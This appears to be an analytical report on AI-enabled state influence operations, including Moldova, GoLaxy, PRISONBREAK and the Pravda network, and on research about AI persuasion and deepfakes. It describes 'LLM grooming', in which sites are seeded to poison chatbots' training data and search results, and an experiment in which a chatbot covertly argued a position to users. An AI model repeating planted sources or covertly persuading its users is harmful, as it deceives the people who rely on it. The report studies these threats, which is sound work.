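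The best match in Anthropic's collection comes from Moldova. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to write Russian-language stories from local news and opposition posts. The editor also spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election. The stories appeared on Sputnik's Telegram channel and the state news agency RIA Novosti, and other outlets repeated them so that they looked independently confirmed.

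Russian state media published the work openly, but a chain of outlets disguised where the claims came from. That partial concealment is enough if a sponsor need hide only part of its role. Anthropic published no evidence of an order to defeat Sandu's party, but inventing defamatory stories about a president just before an election is hard to explain as image promotion. The operation therefore seems to count as subversion, though its aim is inferred from the content and timing of the stories.

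### What the GoLaxy files prove

In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official at Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 pages of documents from the Beijing company GoLaxy. The company had described AI personas that could study a person and adapt to them, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. Goldstein and the political scientist Brett Benson released the files as an archive and, in *The GoLaxy Documents*, called the company's work an "AI-driven influence machine".

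*The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025), an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune first published in The New York Times, goes further and interprets the files as showing that GoLaxy had already used its technology in Hong Kong and Taiwan. It also reports profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. But it acknowledges that the files contained no examples of the personas' conversations and that nobody had publicly confirmed formal government control. GoLaxy denied building a bot network or supporting activities in Hong Kong or Taiwan. When The New York Times asked the company for comment, pages began disappearing from its website, including a section on government relationships. The disappearances are suspicious but don't establish what the company did for its government clients.

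Ohlberg describes more modest capabilities. Researchers who examined fake accounts named in the files found them at an early stage of development. Fully autonomous systems seemed to be mostly in testing, and GoLaxy lacked money and had struggled to create personas on Facebook. A company selling to the state has good reason to exaggerate its abilities, so its admissions of difficulty are more credible than its claims of success.

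The Taiwan material comes closest to subversion. Before the 2024 election, GoLaxy suggested ways to undermine the governing Democratic Progressive Party and recommended using bot networks to exploit divisions between parties. If a Chinese agency commissioned that advice and carried it out, the case would meet all five elements, provided that Taiwan counts as a state. Beijing says it doesn't, but letting a sponsor's own territorial claim decide the matter would exclude one of the most obvious applications of the concept. Hong Kong doesn't meet the statehood condition because it is part of China. The American profiles show preparation at most.

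OpenAI's February report contains another proposal of this kind. A user linked to Rybar, a Russia-origin media network, asked ChatGPT to edit a plan for an election interference team, apparently in Africa, with local agents and large events. A separate proposal, for Madagascar, included the idea of inflaming protests. The most ambitious project had a budget of up to $600,000 a year, but OpenAI found no matching activity on the ground. A sales proposal can show a hostile aim, but it doesn't prove that anyone bought the service.

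### When the first reader is a chatbot

Operators can also try to reach people through chatbots. In February 2024 the French agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 pro-Russian websites, now usually called the Pravda network. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the network published over 3.6 million articles that year, and describes filtering its sites out of a language model's training data. The sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to NewsGuard research reported in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

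Researchers call the deliberate seeding of such material *LLM grooming*, after the large language models behind chatbots. It could work if a developer trains a model on the articles, or if a chatbot with web search finds them when a user asks a question. NewsGuard concluded that the network worked by trying to affect chatbots' answers "rather than by targeting human readers", as quoted in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). In NewsGuard's test of ten chatbots, about a third of the answers repeated the network's false claims.

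"Influence operation" can still fit, because the chatbot's users are an audience even if the chatbot isn't one in the ordinary sense. Bismarck also reached the French public through intermediaries when he paid journalists, although the journalists knew who was paying. Yadav and colleagues' definition covers attempts to affect "an audience or an outcome", so it can include operations that go through a chatbot. Definitions that mention only what an audience thinks need a broader reading, in which the chatbot is the channel and the user is the target. Maschmeyer's version of subversion may describe the method best, because the operator exploits how a system chooses its sources and turns it against the people who rely on it.

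It is much less certain that the method works as intended. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots from Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. They found that 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. A University of Technology Sydney article sceptical of the grooming theory (UTS, 2025) cites these figures. Alyukov and colleagues think such references mostly reflect data voids, which are topics that reliable sources have written little about. Their sample was small, but the results cast doubt on the idea that the volume of articles alone was enough to dominate the chatbots' answers.

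*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a much larger study, supports a similar conclusion. It collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6 percent of Russian-language answers, compared with 9.8 percent in English and 4.0 percent in Latvian. The share didn't rise before the vote, which suggests that the main cause was how the assistants select sources in each language, rather than a surge in publishing timed for the election. However, a network that publishes all year wouldn't necessarily need such a surge.

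Chatbots also pass on Russian state media without any grooming. Reporters Without Borders found that most of them give users access to content from EU-sanctioned outlets, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). Lawfare separates deliberate grooming from cases in which a false story spreads so widely that chatbots pick it up by accident.

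But a data void doesn't rule out manipulation, because operators can look for subjects that reliable outlets have ignored and publish on them. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) describes a test of two models on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Both repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven out of ten answers. That rate isn't comparable with Alyukov and colleagues' 5 percent, because the testers deliberately chose gaps, but it does show how useful a gap could be to an operator who fills it before reliable outlets do.

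None of these studies can settle whether the Pravda network is subversive, because they measure chatbots' answers, while the definition depends on the operators' intent. If Russian officials built the network to change other countries' policies through chatbots, it is subversion even if chatbots rarely repeat its claims. If the operators only wanted more copies of Russian news online, then any repetition of its false claims by chatbots is accidental.

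### Why the aim is so hard to prove

Investigators established deception in nearly every operation described here and identified a state sponsor with reasonable confidence in about half. Direct evidence of a hostile political aim is rarer and usually comes from something an operator wrote.

Even a complete record of an operator's prompts may reveal only their assignment. An employee of a Chinese contractor might know that today's task is to produce 20 comments about electricity prices, but not whether the client wants to slow American AI, satisfy a superior or test a new set of accounts. Operators also write reports to their managers partly to promote themselves. Investigators can check public posts for a hashtag that operators claim to have used, but they can't check a claimed purpose that way.

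A workable rule would treat the aim as established when an operator's instructions name a rival's leader, institution or policy as something to damage or change. The aim would be likely when the content consistently presents one of these as something to damage or change, and no innocent or purely commercial purpose explains the content equally well. Otherwise the entry should stay "unknown". Operators could respond by choosing blander words. Similarly, when Claude flagged the political criteria for scoring staff, the user in Bangui gave them neutral names and kept using them.

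The table applies this rule to the published evidence. "Likely" marks an inference that new evidence could overturn. Entries for proposals describe what the operation would have involved.

| Case | State sponsor | Rival state as target | Action inside its domestic politics | Hostile aim | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takaichi campaign | Likely, Chinese police | Yes, Japan | Yes | Yes, in a written plan | Yes |
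| Harassment of Chinese dissidents | Likely, Chinese police | No, individuals | No | Toward critics, not a state | Yes |
| Data Center Bandwagon | Likely, through a contractor | Yes, United States | Yes | Unknown, possibly account-building | Yes |
| Tech and Tariffs | Unknown | Yes, United States | Yes | Likely | Yes |
| International Burke Institute | Unknown | Yes, including Germany and France | Yes, in part | Likely in part, mixed with image promotion | Yes |
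| Central African Republic | Yes, Russia | No, a partner government | Not in a rival's politics | Toward France and the local opposition | Yes |
| UAE operation | Yes, UAE officials | No, mainly a movement | Unclear | Yes, toward the movement | Yes |
| MEK-linked operation | None identified | Yes, Iran | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Iranian institutions | Yes, Iran | In part | Unclear | Likely | Yes |
| Sputnik Moldova | Yes, Russian state media | Yes, Moldova | Yes | Likely | In part |
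| GoLaxy's Taiwan proposals | Unknown | Yes, if Taiwan counts as a state | Proposed, not proven | Yes, in the proposals | Yes, by design |
| Rybar's African proposals | Unknown | Unclear | Proposed, not proven | Likely, in part | Unclear |
| Pravda network | Likely, Russia | Yes, several states | Likely | Unknown | Likely |

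## Which political uses of AI does the definition of subversion leave out?

American campaigns and political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, according to Poynter reporting relayed by Deck (2026). For comparison, Quelle and colleagues cite leaked documents that put the yearly budget of Russia's whole digital influence system in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The American advertisements were not subversion in Kastner and Wohlforth's sense, because no foreign state was behind them. Their definition also leaves out, or only partly covers, the work of firms for hire and the propaganda that governments publish under their own names.

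### Campaign advertisements and other domestic fakes

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found 33 AI-generated or AI-enhanced advertisements in May 2026, costing about $20 million. By early September it had found 164, costing just under $80 million, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Its October release, *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), put the total at $137 million. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) adds that this covered 220 advertisements, and that the group had detected less than $50,000 of such spending in 2024. Republican campaigns and committees accounted for 88 percent of the money.

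These sums are still a small part of American campaign spending. Total advertising for the midterms had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the group's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so the known AI advertisements accounted for less than 3 percent of the total. Some campaigns use AI only to replace stock footage, such as a handshake, so not all of the money pays for deepfakes.

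The researchers think their count is too low. They find AI advertisements through news reports, AI disclaimers and their staff's suspicions, so they miss any that use AI discreetly. In September, 69 percent of the advertisements they had found carried no AI disclaimer. The true share is probably higher, because searching for disclaimers finds only advertisements that have them.

James Talarico was a frequent subject of AI fakes. Ken Paxton's campaign showed an AI-generated Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender. PolitiFact reported that over several days an outside group, Citizens for Sanity, posted six ads that used AI-generated content to mock him, some of them showing a lifelike Talarico. Counting the Republican committee's video and Storm-1516's false accuser, a Texan could have seen fakes from at least four sources, only one of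 them linked to a foreign state.

The three domestic sources don't meet the first two requirements for subversion, a state sponsor and a rival state as the target. The definition is better for leaving them out, because parties exist to weaken their opponents and change policy. If the definition didn't require a foreign state, every opposition party would meet the requirement of a hostile aim.

The case for leaving out domestic actors is weaker when they hide their identity. Swed and Giemza, in *Elections, AI, and Influence Campaigns*, describe a network of 171 fake accounts in Ghana's 2024 general election. Its operators used ChatGPT to promote one party and smear the opposition leader. Their support for that party suggests that somebody in Ghana was behind the accounts, although a foreign government could have paid for the same posts. If the sponsor was Ghanaian, the campaign wasn't subversion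 under this definition, even though it deceived voters much as a foreign network would have.

This result is defensible. Ghana's police and courts can deal with a Ghanaian operator, but a foreign government is mostly beyond their reach, so it helps to have a word that marks the difference. However, the word gives an election agency no reason to act against the 171 accounts.

A government can also use AI against its own citizens. In January 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, in which Armstrong's expression was neutral. About 30 minutes later the White House posted an AI-altered version that showed her in tears, according to The Cairo Review's *The War over Wartime Narratives*. This case involves a state sponsor but no rival state, so "propaganda" and "disinformation" describe it better than "subversion"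 does.

Some domestic groups openly try to change what chatbots tell voters, which is what researchers suspect the Pravda network of doing covertly. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) describes CampSight, a platform from the left-wing group Run for Something that tracks what language models say about candidates and recommends ways to influence it. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation studies which sources the models cite. "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," its director, Eric Wilson, told The Atlantic. A campaign that fills gaps in the public record with accurate pages about its candidate, even if it writes them for chatbots, is doing ordinary publicity.

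### Firms with several clients

In 2025 Anthropic reported that it had banned a business selling "influence as a service". The operators used Claude to run more than 100 fake social media accounts for clients with different political aims. Claude wrote material for the accounts and decided when each should comment on, like or share real users' posts. Some of the messages resembled those of state campaigns, but Anthropic did not confirm that a state was paying for them.

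*We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, describes two other firms that sold similar services, Team Jorge and Archimedes Group. Both Israeli companies ran covert campaigns for clients around the world and advertised current or past connections to Israeli intelligence. Such connections don't make a firm's work an act of the Israeli state, since a former intelligence officer may sell fake accounts to a mining company purely as a business.

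International law sets a strict standard for attributing a private group's conduct to a state. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for funding the Contras but not for the Contras' own acts, because the evidence didn't show that the United States had effective control over their operations.

Kastner and Wohlforth's concept of subversion doesn't require a state to control everything written on its behalf. Bismarck did not have to dictate every article by the journalists he bribed. If a government hires a firm to run a campaign that will weaken a rival or change its policy, the purchase is a hostile act by a state, whoever writes the posts. It would not be subversion if a government hired the same firm to promote tourism, or if a private client hired it to attack a foreign president.

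"Subversion" therefore describes a campaign, not a firm or a set of accounts. The same fake persona could attack a government for one client and promote a hotel chain for another. This makes the concept awkward for AI companies to apply, because they ban whole accounts.

Requiring a state sponsor is still right in principle, but it gives states a reason to hire firms. The better a firm hides its clients' identities, the more often the entry for "state sponsor" will remain "unknown". Swed and Giemza expect more people to enter this business, because a few operators with AI agents can now do work that once took hundreds of employees in St Petersburg.

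### PRISONBREAK and the Twelve-Day War

A contractor may also have run PRISONBREAK, the Citizen Lab's name for a network of more than 50 fake X profiles that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. The profiles were all created in 2023, but 99.5 percent of their posts date from January 2025 or later. When Israel started bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, the network immediately shared footage of supposed unrest. Two days later it told Iranians to withdraw their money from cash machines, and at least two of the posts it used showed signs of AI generation. From 20 June it asked Iranians to shout "Death to Khamenei" from their balconies at 8 p.m., and presented other people's recordings as scenes from the operators' own neighbourhoods.

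On 23 June, between 11:17 a.m. and 12:18 p.m., Israeli forces struck Evin Prison in Tehran, which holds many political prisoners. Iranian authorities said the strike killed 80 people. At 12:05, while the strikes continued, a PRISONBREAK account posted an AI-generated video of an explosion at the prison's entrance. Several international news outlets republished it as real, and BBC Persian later found that it was fake. From 12:36, the accounts told people in Tehran to go to the prison and free the inmates, and said the area was safe. One of these posts got 46,000 views, but the appeal did not bring people to the prison.

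Fittarelli and colleagues could not conclusively attribute the network. They rated the likelihood that the Israeli government ran it, directly or through a contractor, as "high". They rated the likelihood for an American agency as "medium-high" and for any other government as "low". The first two explanations could hardly both be probable unless the two governments worked together, so the ratings make more sense as grades of how well each explanation fits the evidence.

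Much of the case for attributing the network to Israel rests on the operators' apparent advance knowledge of the strike, for which the evidence is good but not decisive. The video appeared 48 minutes after the first explosion, and Fittarelli and colleagues accept that a professional group could conceivably have made it that quickly without a warning. But the network posted a second, professionally edited video within an hour of the last strike, which makes preparation more likely. The operators also worked hours that suit the Middle East, and the report links them, with medium confidence, to an openly pro-Israeli account that uses an AI-generated presenter.

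For the subversion test, it doesn't matter whether Israel or the United States ran the operation, since both are states and both bombed Iran that month. All three of the report's hypotheses name a government. The classification would change if an exile group had acted alone, and exiles do run such operations, as the MEK-linked case shows. But an exile group probably wouldn't have known about the strike in advance, so a state sponsor is likely. The other four elements are clear. Few AI-enabled operations have stated the aim of regime change so plainly.

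The remaining objection is that PRISONBREAK took place during a war and not "short of war". Kastner's view that subversion always accompanies war answers most of it. The accounts had also been posting for months before the bombing began, and after the ceasefire of 24 June they turned to posting about water and electricity shortages. In August they spread a fake song in which AI versions of three Iranian singers, all previously imprisoned for supporting the 2022–23 protests, called for an uprising. Excluding wartime would mean calling the same accounts subversive until 12 June, something else for twelve days, and subversive again afterwards, which would make little sense.

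The test is less selective in wartime because each side nearly always wants to weaken the other, so a hostile aim no longer separates subversion from other acts. A forged radio order that sends an enemy tank column down the wrong road is hostile, covert and takes effect on a rival's territory, but it is military deception. Classification in wartime therefore depends mostly on whether an operation acts inside the rival's domestic politics. PRISONBREAK meets this requirement because the accounts addressed civilians about who should govern them. Taken alone, the posts about cash machines would be closer to economic sabotage.

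The worst thing the network did was invite civilians to a prison less than 20 minutes after the bombing stopped, and neither "subversion" nor "influence operation" conveys that.

### Propaganda under a state's own name

Israeli leaders pursued a similar aim openly. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called on Iranians to stand up to their regime, and Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar reposted the fabricated Evin video on X under his own name. Iran used AI in the same conflict. Quelle and colleagues report that in 2025 and 2026 its state actors flooded social media with AI-generated images and video exaggerating its military strength. The sources the researchers monitor include open state media and the accounts of officials and diplomats, as well as disguised websites.

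When an Iranian ambassador posts such a clip from an official account, concealment is missing. Kastner and Wohlforth's Level 1, which covers propaganda and open endorsement, doesn't require concealment but still requires the other four elements. A fake video of a burning American warship, made to reassure viewers in Tehran, still isn't subversion, because it doesn't act inside American politics. The same video could qualify if Iranian officials aimed it at American voters to convince them that the war was unwinnable and that Congress should end it. Level 1 therefore includes some of Iran's open propaganda, depending on its audience and purpose.

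Counting open propaganda as subversion would make subversion hard to distinguish from ordinary news. Xinhua, China's state news agency, published an article about AI in the midterms the day before the vote. It reported the Wesleyan Media Project's October figures correctly and quoted American academics who worry about misinformed voters. The article could be Level 1 subversion if Chinese officials wanted it to discredit American democracy, but it was ordinary news if they wanted to inform readers. Nothing in the article shows which they intended, and the same problem would arise with almost any critical report by a state broadcaster.

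Leaving out open propaganda therefore seems mostly a strength, because readers who know that a story comes from a foreign government can allow for its interests. AI weakens this argument a little, because a government can be open about its identity while hiding that an image is fake. Anyone who saw the White House picture of Armstrong knew who had posted it, but someone who hadn't seen the original photograph could easily have believed the tears were real. Rules on labelling synthetic content cover this kind of deception, but the test's fifth element doesn't, because it concerns only the sponsor.

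### The opposite problem

"Influence operation" can cover every case here, but in its broadest sense it also covers the rest of the $7 billion that American campaigns spent on advertising. Yadav and colleagues accept this and use separate criteria to identify the unacceptable operations. People who use the term casually often don't apply such criteria. A reader of Xinhua's article, for example, could easily conclude that the candidates were running an "information operation", because the article follows a list of provocative campaign advertisements with a remark by Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower, that anyone can now run a high-quality one very cheaply.

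Definitions that require deception exclude most ordinary campaigning. Paxton's advertisement is a difficult case for Anthropic, however, because its definition mentions fabricated content, and a company applying that definition has to judge how viewers will understand a joke. The crayon suggests a caricature that few viewers would take literally, but the invented monologue could mislead someone who knew little about Talarico.

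The table compares the five-element test with Yadav and colleagues' broad definition of an influence operation and OpenAI's narrow one.

| Case | Subversion? | Influence operation, as Yadav and colleagues define it? | Influence operation, as OpenAI defines it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary campaign leaflet | No | Yes | No |
| AI advertisement that names its sponsor | No | Yes | Usually not |
| Ghana network | No, unless a foreign rival paid for it | Yes | Yes |
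| "Influence as a service" | Only campaigns that a hostile state bought | Yes | Yes |
| PRISONBREAK | Likely | Yes | Yes |
| AI video on an Iranian embassy's account | Only at Level 1, if aimed at a rival's politics | Yes | Usually not |

OpenAI's definition covers the hidden networks and excludes the leaflet. But it puts the Ghana network and PRISONBREAK in the same category, although the Ghana network promoted a party in an election and PRISONBREAK was probably a government's attempt to bring down an enemy state during a war.

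## Do AI-enabled operations change votes or weaken trust in institutions?

Kastner and Wohlforth define subversion by intent, so an operation can be subversion even if it fails. Whether AI-enabled operations do damage is a separate question that involves three different outcomes. An operation may change people's opinions or votes, reach a large audience, or lower trust in institutions such as elections, courts and the press.

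Only the loss of trust bears directly on the claim that foreign states are eroding institutions. A fake post can turn someone against a tariff without reducing their trust in the vote count, and a video can reach a million people who all recognise it as fake. Researchers have studied effects on opinions most thoroughly and effects on trust least, although the claim about erosion depends mainly on trust.

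### Persuasion in a paid conversation

In the largest experiments, people exchange messages with a chatbot that tries to change their minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports 76,977 responses from adults in the UK, using 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for up to ten turns (nine minutes on average), and rated it again. The most persuasive standard model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved agreement by almost 12 points compared with a control group.

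The 12-point change on this scale is an average. It could come from many people becoming somewhat less sure of their view, and it doesn't mean that 12 percent of people changed sides.

Factual claims were more persuasive than psychological techniques. A model told to use facts and evidence had a 27 percent larger effect than one told only to be persuasive, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, but about 30 percent of its claims were inaccurate. The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

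Hackenburg and colleagues had a small, freely downloadable model write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. A covert operator can run such a small model on a laptop, where no AI company can refuse a request or close the account. However, the second model in the study was a version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI controls.

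Chatbots can also shift people's choice of candidate. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2025, in which a brief chat moved potential voters toward the candidate they liked less. Before the 2024 US election, chatbots arguing for Trump or Harris moved the other candidate's voters by at most about four points on a 100-point scale. The shifts in Canada and Poland were nearer ten points. Lin and colleagues measured what people said about the candidates, not how they later voted.

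There is also some evidence about behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested whether people would sign real petitions after talking to an AI, and found sizeable effects. But a conversation that changes someone's opinion doesn't necessarily get them to act, and information-dense arguments work less well for prompting action.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with expert human persuaders. Across attitude experiments and a fundraising experiment, 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations. AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. When the researchers limited AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, it did no better than debaters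 who had practised against it. AI's advantage seems to come mainly from supplying a lot of information quickly, which helps only if people are willing to read it.

Most of the effect also wears off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An operator who wants votes would do best to reach people shortly before an election, while lasting changes in opinion would probably require repeated contact.

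### Persuasion outside an experiment

Participants in these experiments are paid to discuss a subject that the researchers chose. Someone scrolling through X may look at a fake post for only a second or two, among posts from friends and news outlets that contradict it. They can doubt the account, ignore the subject or close the app.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, reading a 200-word message written by AI moved participants' views by about seven points, while a conversation with the same model moved them by about ten. An ordinary post probably has a much smaller effect than even the message did, because participants had agreed to read the message.

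Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured the difference between an experiment and everyday use more directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. In one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

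Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views vary), compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. In a hypothetical vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the hidden persuasion would have shifted support by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

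The hidden persuasion was weak partly because it was rare. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw it do so. But the chatbot made its case more than twice as often to people whose usual conversations gave it more openings, and they were no more persuaded. A few sentences in a chat about household budgets are much easier to ignore than a conversation devoted to the subject. Users in the hidden-persuasion group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it.

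Velez and colleagues simulated a company secretly changing its own chatbot, and most foreign operators have less control than that. Storm-1516 can't decide what ChatGPT tells a voter in Houston every day. It can publish material for chatbots to find, as the Pravda network does, and Velez and colleagues think biased sources could have larger effects than the instructions they gave the chatbot. But they chose a subject on which few Americans hold firm views, and they expect even smaller effects in a high-profile election. People also rarely discuss voting with chatbots. In late September 2026, according to Anthropic figures that they cite, about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent included a request for a voting recommendation.

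A one-point shift could still decide a close race. The harder problem for a foreign operator is getting the message to enough voters.

### How far operations spread

Investigators often rate an operation's reach on the *breakout scale*, which Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale*, a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution. The scale has six categories that investigators can apply as soon as they find an operation, using only evidence outsiders can observe.

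| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

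A high rating doesn't prove that an operation changed anything. PRISONBREAK's fake video of Evin Prison reached Category Four when international news outlets republished it as real, and Category Five when Israel's foreign minister shared it. Yet the network's appeal to people in Tehran to free the inmates failed. The Category Five rating is doubtful if Israel ran the network, because the minister would then have been promoting his own government's work.

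The Talarico video reached at least Category Two, since it spread among several groups of users on X. A higher rating is hard to assign because reporters brought the video to many people who would not otherwise have seen it, but did so to explain that it was false. The scale also has no obvious place for a chatbot that repeats the accusation to one user at a time.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes a framework that would cover such cases by considering individual conversations with AI, information contained in the models themselves, and how well fake personas fit into real communities. The last factor matters for operators like the "influence as a service" business that Anthropic banned. Its personas were meant to build relationships with other users, which an operator can do for months without a popular post.

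Most known AI-enabled operations have spread very little by the usual measures. *Cheap Tricks*, a review for Graphika (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), examined nine campaigns, most of them pro-Russian or pro-Chinese. AI helped the operators produce more material faster, but most of it was crude and few real users engaged with it. One network, very likely based in China, used AI to rewrite articles from the state broadcaster CGTN and hide where they came from, but left CGTN's logo on some of the pictures. The Russian operation CopyCop set up more than 200 websites in 2025, and its operators sometimes published their instructions to the AI by mistake.

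Engagement can be a poor measure of audience, though. The pro-Chinese YouTube channels known as Shadow Play drew 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers, but some of their videos received no comments. Bots may account for some of the views, but many people watch videos without commenting. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy also report that the French agency VIGINUM rated CopyCop's visibility as very high, despite minimal engagement with its posts.

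DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia, was much more successful. Its operators copied articles from other outlets almost word for word until 20 September 2023, when they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed 22,889 articles from the months before and after the switch. Daily output rose to about 2.4 times its earlier level, and the site covered a wider range of subjects. Wack and colleagues then showed articles about Ukraine from both periods to 880 Americans. The AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the older ones, and readers found the site equally credible. Other things may have changed at DC Weekly that month, but the operators clearly published more without sacrificing quality.

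The site also helped spread a false story that the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress, which puts it in Category Five. AI may have contributed little to the story's spread. Wack and colleagues describe the invented stories as carefully crafted, and think the rewritten news served mainly to make the site look genuine.

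The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI found no meaningful spread of the "Data Center Bandwagon" comments beyond the operators' own activity, whereas the Talarico video spread widely within a day. Both results would fit a pattern in which most operations fail and a few spread widely, usually because prominent accounts share them. If so, the low average engagement in Graphika's review is less reassuring than it seems, because a sponsor who can cheaply make hundreds of attempts needs only a few to succeed.

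A huge audience doesn't guarantee an effect, as Russia's 2016 campaign illustrates. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, a team of 400 at Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week at its peak and reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook. A 2023 study by Gregory Eady and colleagues compared Americans' survey answers with the posts in their Twitter feeds. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to Russian accounts, and most of the exposure was among strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between seeing the posts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. Their study covered only Twitter, could have missed a small effect and did not test whether the campaign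 had lowered trust in the election.

### Doubts about real evidence

Fakes could weaken trust without convincing anyone of a particular lie, if people stop believing true reports as well. A politician can exploit that distrust by dismissing a genuine recording as a fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the *liar's dividend*.

*Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports that politicians can gain support by falsely claiming that real scandals about them are fake. In experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, the tactic worked when participants read about a scandal but mostly failed when they watched a video of it. The false claims generally did not reduce participants' trust in the media.

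Video may no longer offer as much protection. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed a German sample of 182 people, mostly students, a real clip of an American state politician slurring during a speech. Some then read a statement in which the politician falsely called the clip a deepfake, and others read an apology. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.0 among those who read the apology.

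Comparing lying with apologizing probably exaggerates the benefit of lying, because an apology admits the fault. Participants' belief that the clip was fake explained only about a sixth of the difference in ratings. Schiff and colleagues used a stricter test, comparing lying about a video with saying nothing, and found that lying rarely helped.

The German experiment also found no effect on trust in the media. People who thought the real clip was manipulated trusted the media somewhat less, but the correlation was weak, and it may exist because people who already distrust the media are quicker to suspect a fake.

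Deepfakes themselves seem to damage individuals more than institutions. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in which fake videos made viewers think worse of a politician, even when they realised the videos were fake. The effect mostly disappeared within a week. A fake video of Nancy Pelosi lowered American viewers' opinion of her but did not make them support the Capitol riot.

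The best-known evidence of a wider effect is an experiment in which Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. Few believed it, but many were unsure, and those who were unsure had less trust in news on social media. This loss of trust is real but limited. Some caution about news on social media is sensible, and the experiment did not measure trust in courts, elections or the press as a whole.

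The liar's dividend also benefits domestic politicians, who can falsely dismiss real evidence as fake without any foreign operation. A state that spread many fakes in a rival country might make such lies easier to believe, but none of these experiments tested that.

### When the news about an operation does the damage

Investigators expose operations to protect voters, but news of an operation may itself reduce confidence in an election. *Americans Knew About Russia's Election Meddling* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2017) reports a survey of more than 1,000 Americans just before and after the 2016 vote. About two-thirds perceived some foreign meddling, and 74 percent of those named Russia, though many of them had probably never noticed a Russian post.

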